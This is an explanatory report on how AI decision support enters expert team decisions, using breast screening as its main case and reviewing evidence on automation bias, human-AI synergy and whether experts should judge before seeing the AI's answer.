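# How AI decision support should enter expert teams' decisions and reviews

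## What does it mean to bring AI advice into a team's decision?

AI decision support is software that gives experts a score, a mark on an image, a recommendation, a list of options, a critique or a summary to help them decide a case. Doctors, judges and officials in public agencies use it. Often several experts make the decision together. They look at the same data, form their own views, settle their differences and sometimes learn later whether they were right. Bringing AI output into such a team's decision means choosing who sees it, when they see it and who checks it.

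Breast screening is a good place to study the process because programmes record every step and missed cancers tend to be found within a few years.

### One mammogram

In England, the National Health Service (NHS) invites women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every three years from about the age of 50 until they turn 71. The mammographer who takes the images writes down any symptom the woman mentions, and office staff check that the note has reached the computer system the readers use. A reader is an expert who examines a case and records a judgement. *Breast screening: guidance for image reading* (2024), the English programme's instructions to its staff, requires two readers for every mammogram. Each records an opinion on whether the woman should return to routine screening or be recalled for further tests. The system has a "blind" setting that hides the first reader's opinion from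 the second, but services do not have to switch it on, and sometimes the second reader can tell the first opinion from the paperwork even when it is on.

A second reader can help because two people don't always miss the same things. Double reading raises cancer detection by about 10%, according to *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service*, the Royal College of Radiologists' audit guide for British units. Roughly one cancer in ten should therefore be one that one reader caught and the other missed. ECIBC, the European Commission's initiative on breast cancer, suggests double reading for organised programmes.

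When the two readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small panel decides. Services can send other cases to arbitration too. For example, a service with a high recall rate may include cases that both readers want to recall, to spare some women needless tests. A cancer that both readers cleared usually won't reach the arbitrator, so the benefit described in the guidance is fewer false alarms, not more cancers found. In Germany's programme, one suspicious reading is enough to trigger a consensus conference between the two original readers and at least one head radiologist (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

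The woman should have her result within two weeks. Suppose it is clear, and eighteen months later she finds a lump that turns out to be malignant. This is an interval cancer, one that appears between screening rounds after a negative result. *Breast screening: reporting, classification and monitoring of interval cancers* (2024) reports that screening in England finds cancer in about 9 of every 1,000 women who attend, and about 3 others develop an interval cancer. About 80% of those interval cancers were not visible on the earlier mammogram. Another 13% showed signs so subtle that most readers would have missed them. Most readers would have caught the other 7%, which amount to about one in every 5,000 women screened.

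The service then has at least two reviewers independently read the old mammogram before they see the images that revealed the cancer, because knowing where a tumour turned up makes it easier to see in the old image. The guidance classifies signs that are obvious only with hindsight as "learning points" rather than errors.

### The stages of an expert decision

Take away the X-rays and a sequence remains that many expert teams would recognise:

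1. Preparation of data: someone gathers the images, test results or files and settles what the experts will see.
2. Individual judgement: each expert studies the case and commits to a view.
3. Group review: the experts compare views, or a further expert or panel settles a dispute.
4. Decision: someone with authority fixes what will happen, and answers for it.
5. Record: the team writes down the result, the reasons and, ideally, each member's own opinion.
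6. Debrief: once something of the outcome is clear, the team goes back over how it decided.

Fields differ in which of these they do properly. A tumour board, where surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists plan a cancer patient's treatment, may go straight from hearing the case to discussing it, before members write down their own views. A judge who sets bail usually has no second reader. Debriefing is harder still when the decision prevents anyone from learning whether it was right. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail never finds out whether he would have come back to court. Feedback is uneven even in screening, where further tests soon show whether a recall was justified but a wrong all-clear can take years to discover.

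### Where an AI output can enter

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies and found three kinds of use for the software: sorting cases, acting as one of the readers, and marking the image while humans keep the whole decision. Other arrangements, some from outside screening, bring the list to six.

| Position | When it comes | What the AI output does | Who can catch a wrong output |
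|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting cases | Before any reading | Determines how many readers see the case, or in what order | Nobody, if the case skips human reading |
| Marking findings | During reading | Points to places on the image, often with a score | The reader looking at the marks |
| Replacing a reader | In place of one reading | Counts as one of two opinions | The remaining reader, and arbitrators if the two differ |
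| Second opinion | After an expert's own judgement | Offers an answer the expert may ignore | The expert, and anyone who reviews the case later |
| Warning | After a decision to clear | Reopens the case | Whoever looks again; nobody, if a needed warning never appears |
| Summary | Before or during a meeting | Condenses the record for the group | Any member who knows the record itself |

Each position covers arrangements that differ in how much they leave to people. Sorting covers the widest range. In its mildest form, every woman still gets a human reading, and the score only determines whether she gets one reader or two. A stronger form clears the lowest-scoring mammograms with no human reading, and the strongest also recalls the highest-scoring women automatically. The German software does neither. It tags low-risk examinations as "normal" in the worklist, and radiologists still read them.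 When software replaces a reader, the safe version sends any disagreement between the human and the software to another human. The lean version skips that step and recalls every woman whom either of them flags.

Software can warn a team early or late in its decision. In the German system, the radiologist reads the images first. If she clears an examination that the software rates as highly suspicious, an alert appears with the suspect area outlined, and she must accept or reject it. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a later warning, used in Aberdeen. The original readers and arbitrators finished their work without seeing the software's output. Further reviewers saw it only if the original team had cleared a woman whom the software would have recalled.

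A summary can steer a team's decision as much as a recommendation can, even though summaries look the most harmless of the six because they don't have to recommend anything. For example, a draft that leaves out a patient's heart condition can change a discussion about treatment.

The software does not determine which of these positions it takes. De Vries and colleagues used one commercial tool to assess 17 workflows, some live and most in simulation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the US Army's handling of the Patriot missile system with the Navy's handling of AEGIS, and concludes that organisations can use the same technology very differently through their procedures, training and certification. A hospital that buys an AI tool therefore still has to decide where the output goes.

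### What can go right and wrong

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a reader, a team or software catches. English screening finds 9 cancers per 1,000 women and has 3 interval cancers per 1,000, which gives a sensitivity of about 75%. If only the interval cancers that most readers would have seen count as misses, the sensitivity is about 98%, so a sensitivity figure means little without a definition of a miss.

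Specificity is the share of non-cases that correctly get the all-clear. Routine reading in the Aberdeen service recalled about 45 women in 1,000, of whom about 10 had cancer. The other 35 were false alarms among some 990 women without a detected cancer, which gives a specificity of about 96%. Screening software produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it counts as suspicious. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but recalls more healthy women, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls.

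Other terms describe what people do with an answer they have seen. Anchoring is the influence of that answer on their later judgement. For example, a second reader who knows that her colleague wrote "normal" may want stronger evidence before she calls a shadow suspicious. Anchoring can occur whether the answer comes from a person or from software, while automation bias concerns software only. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, define it as "the tendency to over-rely on automation". In practice, it means following an automated output without adequate checking, even against contrary evidence. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* separates the resulting errors into two kinds. A radiologist commits an error of commission when she recalls a woman because the software marked a spot, although older images show that the spot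 has not changed in years. She commits an error of omission when she passes over a small mass because the software did not mark it.

Over-reliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, as when a reader clears a woman with cancer because of a low risk score. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. For example, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports that human arbitrators overruled the software's recall for some women whose cancers were found later.

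These last two labels describe how a case turned out, so they do not settle whether the expert behaved unreasonably. Suppose software is right in 95 cases out of 100 and nothing distinguishes the other five. An expert who always follows it will over-rely five times, but may still do better than she would alone. A fair assessment has to count both those five errors and the correct advice she would otherwise have rejected.

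### Where the worry comes from

Concern about people who supervise machines is much older than current AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants, with some examples from the cockpit. She argued that designers see the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, and also has to watch the machine.

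Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what the numbers are.

Taking over is no easier. Manual skill fades without use, and operators learn how a plant behaves only by running it and seeing the results. They also need a feel for the current state of the process. In manually run plants, operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get it. Someone called in suddenly has no time to do this, and has to deal with an unusual fault that demands more skill than a normal day's work. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on skills their operators had learned by hand, which the next generation would not have. The systems that least often need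 intervention might therefore need the most spending on training.

One of Bainbridge's points applies directly to AI advice. If a plant installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for judging which of the computer's decisions to accept. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

How much of this carries over to a team of experts depends on where the AI output enters the decision. Unlike an operator stabilising a reactor, a radiologist can take another minute, pull up older images or ask a colleague, and Bainbridge granted that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. But reading 1,000 mammograms with about a dozen cancers among them is close to watching Bainbridge's display where almost nothing happens. Software that clears the easy cases without a radiologist reading them also takes away practice and fills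 the radiologist's day with hard cases. A warning that appears after the radiologist has made her own judgement doesn't reduce her practice.

Experiments on automation bias began in aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people who worked without it did better. The participants were 80 student volunteers on a basic simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), so the experiment shows that an imperfect aid can worsen performance but gives little evidence of how often this happens to professionals. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), linked poor monitoring to competition for attention from other tasks that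 the operator is doing by hand at the same time. Goddard and colleagues reviewed 74 papers and called automation bias "a fairly robust and generic effect across research fields" (quoted in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*). They also noted that most studies of clinical decision support found better performance overall, but that the support introduced new errors which people often failed to recognise.

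People can also reject good advice. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched the process back to manual on the night shift unless management was present, which she took as a sign of how much their skill meant to them. Psychologists now use the term algorithm aversion for rejecting advice from software that one would accept from a person. People often forgive a program's mistakes less readily than a colleague's. But some experiments have found that people prefer the algorithm's advice, so it would be unwise to design a workflow on the assumption that experts always lean one way. Making readers more suspicious of AI output may reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance by as much.

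### Why a group is a different case

Bainbridge's operator has to judge the machine alone, whereas members of a team can catch one another's mistakes, but only to the extent that their mistakes differ. Suppose each of two readers misses one visible cancer in ten. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same cancer about one time in a hundred. Real pairs probably do worse, since a faint tumour is hard for anyone to see. Now suppose that both use the same software and take an unmarked image as a sign that there is no cancer. When the software misses a cancer, both readers are likely to miss it too. The case then does not normally go to arbitration, because both readers have cleared it.

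Some evidence suggests that adding a second person does not automatically help. In another aviation study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to overlook a problem that the automated devices had failed to indicate, and to follow a wrong directive when other instruments contradicted it. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong directives but no less likely to overlook problems. However, a cockpit crew shares its instruments and works side by side, so the finding applies more to a panel around one screen than to two radiologists who read separately.

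In a meeting, a junior member of an arbitration panel may hesitate to contradict a senior colleague, and may hesitate more if the AI output supports that colleague's view. But output that contradicts the senior colleague can give the junior member a reason to speak up.

Some of this is a design choice. In the German study, each radiologist chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination, and the software did not show its result to the other reader unless that reader had also chosen to use it. In 152,970 of the 260,739 examinations with AI support, only one of the two readers had used it, so the other opinion came from someone who had not seen the AI output. The two opinions stay separate in this way until the consensus conference, where the reader who saw the alert can bring it up.

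## Do experts with AI decide better than experts or AI alone?

Experts who use AI usually decide better than experts who work without it, but they do better than the AI alone much less often. Augmentation means experts with AI do better than experts alone, and synergy means they do better than both experts alone and AI alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% of the time with advice from an AI system. The advice made them more accurate, but they were still less accurate than the AI system alone, which was right 73% of the time.

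A hospital deciding whether to buy a tool needs to compare how well its staff decide with the tool and without it. If it is also deciding how much power staff should have to overrule the tool, it needs to compare staff using the tool with the tool alone, because otherwise it can't tell whether their overrides are helping.

For a team, "experts alone" should mean the team as it already works, which in English breast screening is two readers and an arbitrator. Software that helps a radiologist who reads alone may mostly find cancers that a second reader would have caught anyway. According to *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), existing theory focuses on one human and one AI, but in a larger group the result also depends on who takes part, in what order, and how the group combines their answers. Most of the evidence below also concerns individuals.

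The comparison also depends on how performance is measured. Cancer is so rare among screened women that a program that cleared every mammogram would be right about 99% of the time while missing every cancer.

### The experiments up to 2023

Vaccaro and her colleagues at MIT searched for experiments that reported results for humans alone, AI alone and the two together. They kept 74 of 5,126 papers. These contained 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which yielded 370 effects. To combine different measures, such as accuracy and quality ratings, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

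Combinations of humans and AI did better than humans alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = -0.23, 95% confidence interval -0.39 to -0.07). On the measures used, letting the stronger party work alone would therefore have been better on average.

The average combines two opposite results. When the humans were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = -0.54), although it improved on the humans by more than usual. The research on hotel reviews also included a test in which people classified pictures of birds, with the same interface and an equally accurate AI system. People alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%.

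In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This would explain the bird and hotel review results, but they could not test the hypothesis directly with their data.

The effect also depended on the type of task. When people had to choose between fixed options, combining them with AI led to losses (g = -0.27). When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19), but it rested on only 34 effects and the true effect could be zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. The negative estimate is the relevant one for most decisions in this report, because they are choices between options, such as whether to recall a woman, although a treatment plan is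 closer to a creation task.

These numbers are of little use for predicting how any particular team will perform. Almost all the variation in effects came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance, and the participants included crowdworkers and students as well as doctors. Few experiments gave people much opportunity to learn when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same 74 papers, found tentative evidence of better results where participants received feedback on outcomes.

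The AI systems in the meta-analysis are also old, but the difference in results between strong and weak AI suggests that better AI has not solved the problem since. As AI gets better than the experts it advises, augmentation should grow and synergy should become rarer.

### More recent evidence

In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) reanalysed two studies in which clinicians judged the same chest X-rays or possible melanomas with and without AI. The data cover 8,723 reads in six settings, where a read is one clinician's judgement of one case. Clinicians and AI both gave probabilities, and confidence raised the score only when it was justified. For example, an 80% estimate of disease scored 0.96 if the patient had it and 0.36 if not.

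In all six settings, clinicians with AI scored higher than clinicians alone and lower than the AI alone. For melanoma, AI support raised the clinicians' score by 0.084, but they still scored 0.021 lower than the AI alone. The X-ray gains were much smaller, between 0.002 and 0.019, and two of the four could easily be due to chance. These were reader studies, so they don't show how clinicians behave when a real patient depends on the answer.

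A larger analysis found a similar result, with more exceptions. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. They found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that the combination outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. In Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the physician Rajiva Gupta writes that, in what appears to be the same analysis, clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, and fewer than half of the teams beat both. If even a large minority of teams did so, that would show the gain is achievable in medicine, though a hospital could not assume it.

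*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies that compared clinicians alone, a large language model alone, and the two together. Clinicians with a model did not consistently beat the model alone. In the randomised study reported in *First, do NOHARM* (2025), physicians who could consult GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, still performed worse than leading models working alone. When they used it, they exchanged fewer than two messages with it on average, and they left many of its appropriate recommendations out of their answers. If they had included everything it recommended, their answers would have scored higher than both their actual answers and the model's, so the physicians evidently knew things that the model missed.

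Small trials can't settle whether experts with AI decide better than AI alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found no significant difference between assisted physicians and the AI alone, but the physicians' odds of success could plausibly have been anywhere from less than half to more than three times the AI's.

By contrast, on a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, which Khosravi and Huo cite, the AI agent alone passed 0.67% of the tasks, humans alone passed 18.89%, and the two together passed 31.11%. This fits the older pattern, since the humans were far stronger than the agent and the task was to create something.

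### A worked example

Suppose an expert and an AI system each judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases. The expert gets 80 right and the AI gets 85 right. Both are wrong on 8 cases.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 73 | 7 | 80 |
| Expert wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Suppose also that whenever the expert and the AI agree, their answer stands. That gives 73 right answers and 8 wrong ones that nobody questions. The two disagree on the other 19 cases. Because the question is yes or no, exactly one is right each time, and the expert has to work out which.

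If the expert settles *k* of the 19 correctly, the final score is 73 + *k*, so the most she can reach is 92. She needs at least 8 correct to beat her own 80, and at least 13 to beat the AI's 85.

If the expert tossed a coin for each disagreement, she would settle 9 or 10 correctly on average and score 82 or 83. She would do better than she does alone, without any ability to tell good advice from bad. Augmentation is therefore weak evidence that people are using AI advice well, at least when the AI is stronger than they are.

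Shared mistakes make synergy harder. If the expert and the AI were both wrong on only 3 cases, they would disagree on 29, and the expert would need to settle more than 17 of those correctly (59% instead of 63%). The best possible score would rise to 97. In the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, researchers credit the same mechanism for the success of groups of several humans and several AI systems, whose errors differed systematically. The study used only written cases.

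In practice, when experts and AI disagree, the experts are often the ones who are wrong. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who worked alongside a diagnostic AI were right and the AI wrong in 3.7% to 17.1% of cases, while the physicians were wrong and the AI right in 7.3% to 24.4%. To be more accurate than the AI, the physicians would have needed the first percentage to exceed the second.

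### Formal conditions for synergy

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, generalise this reasoning. Let X be the true answer to a yes-or-no question, H the expert's own answer, A the AI's answer and F the final decision. Their main result uses three conditions:

- Agreement: if H = A, then F is that same answer.
- Human correction: P(A ≠ X | F = H ≠ A) > ½. When the final decision sides with the expert against the AI, the AI is wrong more often than not.
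- Algorithmic correction: P(H ≠ X | F = A ≠ H) > ½. When the final decision sides with the AI against the expert, the expert is wrong more often than not.

If agreement holds, synergy occurs if and only if both human correction and algorithmic correction hold. If the AI is also more accurate than the expert, human correction is enough, because a team that beats the AI then beats the expert too. The same is true of algorithmic correction when the expert is more accurate.

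In the worked example, the expert could accept the AI's answers, which score 85, and override them only where she has a reason to. If she overrides 9 answers and is right on 5, the score becomes 85 + 5 - 4 = 86. Overrides chosen at random would be right only 7 times in 19, or 37%, so she has to recognise the cases where the AI is likely to be wrong. The psychologist Paul Meehl called these "broken leg" cases. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg can safely overrule it. In medicine, an expert might have seen an old scan that the software never received.

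A simple rule based on track records won't do this. Always following the more accurate party only matches that party's 85. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg that rules based only on overall accuracy generally can't produce synergy.

A team can beat both the expert and the AI even if it sometimes rejects an answer they shared. Its net loss from these rejections is the number of correct shared answers it rejected minus the number of wrong ones. The team beats the AI if its right overrides in favour of the expert minus its wrong ones exceed this net loss. It beats the expert if the same is true of the cases where it followed the AI against her. Both conditions follow from the definition of synergy by cancelling terms, so they hold for any yes-or-no decision. A team can't use them to predict whether its overrides will be right, but it can check them afterwards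 if it records the expert's first answer, the AI's answer, the final decision and, eventually, the correct answer.

Campagner and colleagues had such records from seven sets of clinical data. In each, clinicians answered first, then saw the AI output, then decided.

| Task | Experts alone | AI alone | Experts with AI | Right when experts kept their answer against the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 of 440 (46%) |
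| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 of 173 (41%) |
| Bleeding risk, colonoscopy videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 of 1,059 (39%) |
| Inflammation, capsule endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 of 686 (49%) |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 of 839 (59%) |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 of 1,205 (79%) |
| Spinal fractures, X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 of 54 (83%) |

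All seven show augmentation, and the last three also show synergy. The experts were at least marginally better than the AI in those three, and the AI was better in the other four, as we would expect from the older meta-analysis.

In the four failures, clinicians seem to have lost accuracy mainly by rejecting good advice from the AI. The paper instead describes the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Across those four tasks, clinicians and AI disagreed 3,204 times, and the AI was right in 63% of these disagreements, as in the worked example. The clinicians kept their own answer about three times in four, and only 43% of those answers were right. When they switched to the AI's answer, they were right 80% of the time. Telling them to be more sceptical of the AI would therefore probably have lowered their accuracy further.

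All four failures used a simulated AI, while two of the three successes used a real one, so the type of AI may partly explain the difference in results. The clinicians had also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them reluctant to change it. A Stanford-led trial has compared answering before seeing the AI's answer with answering after.

### Does better advice lead to better outcomes?

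All these studies measure the quality of answers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits for human-AI teams, but usually in short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

In a trial in Kenya that followed patients, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics around Nairobi to work with or without an AI assistant (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Clinical officers are practitioners with a three-year diploma who provide much of the country's primary care. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, read what the officer typed into the patient's record and offered guidance without being asked, which the officer was free to ignore.

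Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with the assistant had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis, and about the same increase in the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. An earlier study in the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with a nearly identical tool.

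Patients did not clearly benefit. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The 16 clinics did not contribute evenly to the two groups, and after adjustment for clinic and officer the odds ratio was 0.77, in the AI's favour. But the confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, which includes no effect. In absolute terms, the result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

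This rules out a large benefit in these clinics over two weeks, but not a small one. Few treatments failed in either group, and the clinics already had regular audits and feedback, which left less to improve. The reviewers judged care from what the officers wrote down, so better notes may have made the improvement in care look larger than it was.

The officers also often did not fully follow good advice. Experts examined 1,000 cases in which the assistant had raised its most serious alert, and rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 of them. Across all 1,000 cases, the officers followed the advice fully in 195, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officer's choice to follow the advice or not justified in only 284. Following the advice more fully might have helped more patients, but the trial was not designed to test this.

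The study also had no group treated by AI alone, so it can show augmentation but not synergy. It is hard to see how such a group could have existed, because the assistant worked from notes that a human had taken after talking to and examining the patient.

### When AI alone is not an option

Many people in medicine would say that AI alone is the wrong comparison. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant question is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians alone, because regulators require human oversight and AI's role is to support decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that this comparison is useful where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

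This reply is right about the decision to adopt a tool. A hospital that must have a doctor decide every case gains nothing by rejecting a tool that improves its doctors' decisions just because the tool would do even better alone. In the worked example, an expert who improves from 80 to 83 helps three more patients.

The reply is weaker as a reason to ignore the AI's own score. A team that knows only that it went from 80 to 83 may conclude that its process works well. If it also knows that the AI scored 85, it can see that its overrides are lowering its accuracy and check which ones are responsible. It may then ask for a written reason before an override or send disagreements to a second expert, both of which keep a human in the decision.

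US regulators already allow AI to make some medical decisions on its own. Gupta notes that in 2025 the Food and Drug Administration cleared UpDoc, which gives insulin doses to adults with type 2 diabetes within limits set by a clinician. Sorting software that clears low-risk mammograms would also work without a human reader. Hospitals often have to choose which cases the AI handles alone, and to choose sensibly they need to know how it performs on those cases. Dividing the work this way might even produce better results than experts or AI alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of the task to humans and AI in advance, and the results were inconclusive.

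Calling a system "not safe" requires evidence, and human supervision doesn't automatically make a system safer. Physicians may sometimes lower the accuracy of the AI they supervise, according to a summary by epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. The four failures in the table are examples of this. Still, average accuracy is not the same as safety. A doctor who wrongly overrules the AI on ten minor cases but stops one fatal dose may be well worth having. The AI may also fail on a new scanner or an unfamiliar group of patients, where its past score is no guide. Catching errors like these is the strongest reason to keep a human, and a team that keeps one for this reason should check that its members do catch them.

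Measuring both baselines takes planning, because a team that works with AI sees only the joint result. The AI alone is easier to score, since the team can save each output and compare it with the outcome once that is known. Scoring the experts alone requires them to read some cases without the AI. Khosravi and Huo propose choosing these cases at random, with more readings for whichever comparison is harder to settle. In simulations of a team that beat both baselines, their method detected this 77% of the time when one comparison was much harder than the other, against 65% for a standard method at the same cost. It did worse than the standard method when the two comparisons were about equally hard.

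## Should experts judge a case before they see the AI's answer?

An expert can record a judgement before seeing the AI's answer (AI-second) or only after seeing it (AI-first). AI-second puts an independent opinion on record, but the expert may then cling to it. With AI-first, the expert may follow the AI when it is wrong. Experiments have not found either order to be better for every purpose.

### The arguments for each order

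The main argument for having experts judge a case before they see the AI's answer is that their judgment is then independent of it. A radiologist who clears a mammogram because the software marked nothing has added little to the software's result.

Anchoring is the usual reason to expect a radiologist's opinion to change if she sees the AI's answer first. In *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment with consumers, AI summaries influenced people's opinions more when shown before other users' reviews than when shown after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. The experiment didn't test radiologists, but the result suggests that AI output gets some of its influence from coming first.

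A recorded first judgement also lets the team see what the AI output changed. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents rated mammograms, reassessed them with AI output and gave a reason for each change. When they changed a rating, they sometimes said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as often said they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. A hospital that kept only the final ratings could not tell these cases apart. The record may also matter to jurors if a patient sues.

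The arguments against AI-second are that it takes time, irritates experts and lets them become attached to their first view. The expert has to reopen a case she had finished, and changing her answer means admitting that the first was wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 answers in which 27 participants had first disagreed with an AI. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer, even after controlling for whether each side was right. More confident participants therefore resisted good advice as well as bad. This may also explain why clinicians rejected so much good advice in four of the datasets described earlier.

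People do not always stick to their first view, though. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts assessed a case, saw the AI's recommendation and then assessed the case again. In their final assessments, they gave the AI's recommendation a weight of about 0.5 and their own first view slightly more. An expert who began at 20 and saw an AI estimate of 60 would end up near 40. The AI's influence seemed to grow under time pressure. Moving halfway is not necessarily a mistake, since the average of two estimates is often better than either. Moving halfway is also easier on a numerical scale than on a yes-or-no question, where changing an answer means reversing it.

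### How wrong advice affects experts who see it first

The best-known evidence against showing experts the AI's answer first comes from mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

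| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience only partly protected the radiologists. But the review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and wrong unusually often. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones. It didn't compare seeing the AI's answer before judging a case with seeing it afterwards, so it can't show that recording a first judgement would have helped.

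In a more recent experiment with a real product, ten readers examined 60 mammography cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with AI support, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, reports that the readers worked in the English screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. On the 14 cancers that the software had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI support. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at those images slightly less closely.

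When the software wrongly marked a healthy breast, however, the readers did better with it than without it, and their specificity on those cases rose from 21% to 39%. The software marked areas with suspicion scores as low as 10 out of 100, and a low score may have reassured readers who were already worried. In one normal case where the highest score was 35, six of the ten readers marked an area for recall when they worked alone, but only two did so with the AI.

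Very experienced readers may sometimes resist false alarms altogether. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable without false AI findings, but only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with and without them. With so few readings, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on very experienced readers.

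### Making people commit or wait

Cognitive forcing means arranging a decision so that people have to think before they can take a shortcut. Doctors already used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose, and *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. In the experiment, 199 online workers saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first and then decide whether to revise their answer.

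When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, participants who immediately saw its suggestion followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those using the three forcing designs. Forcing raised the share of right answers on these questions from 8% to 27%, but people without AI got 49% right.

Across all questions, accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%), which suggests that people who relied less on wrong advice also relied less on right advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to simply waiting for the AI's answer. Participants who liked and trusted a design more also tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so a hospital that chooses the design its staff prefer may choose badly.

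*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists, who examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI output together with the image, and eight saw it after making a provisional diagnosis.

The AI-first group reported 71% of the findings the AI flagged, against 65% in the AI-second group. When the AI-second group disagreed with the AI, they revised only about 5% of their judgements, and they rated the AI less useful. Both groups spent about 190 seconds on each image, so the extra step did not measurably slow the AI-second group, but the groups were small and individual speeds varied widely.

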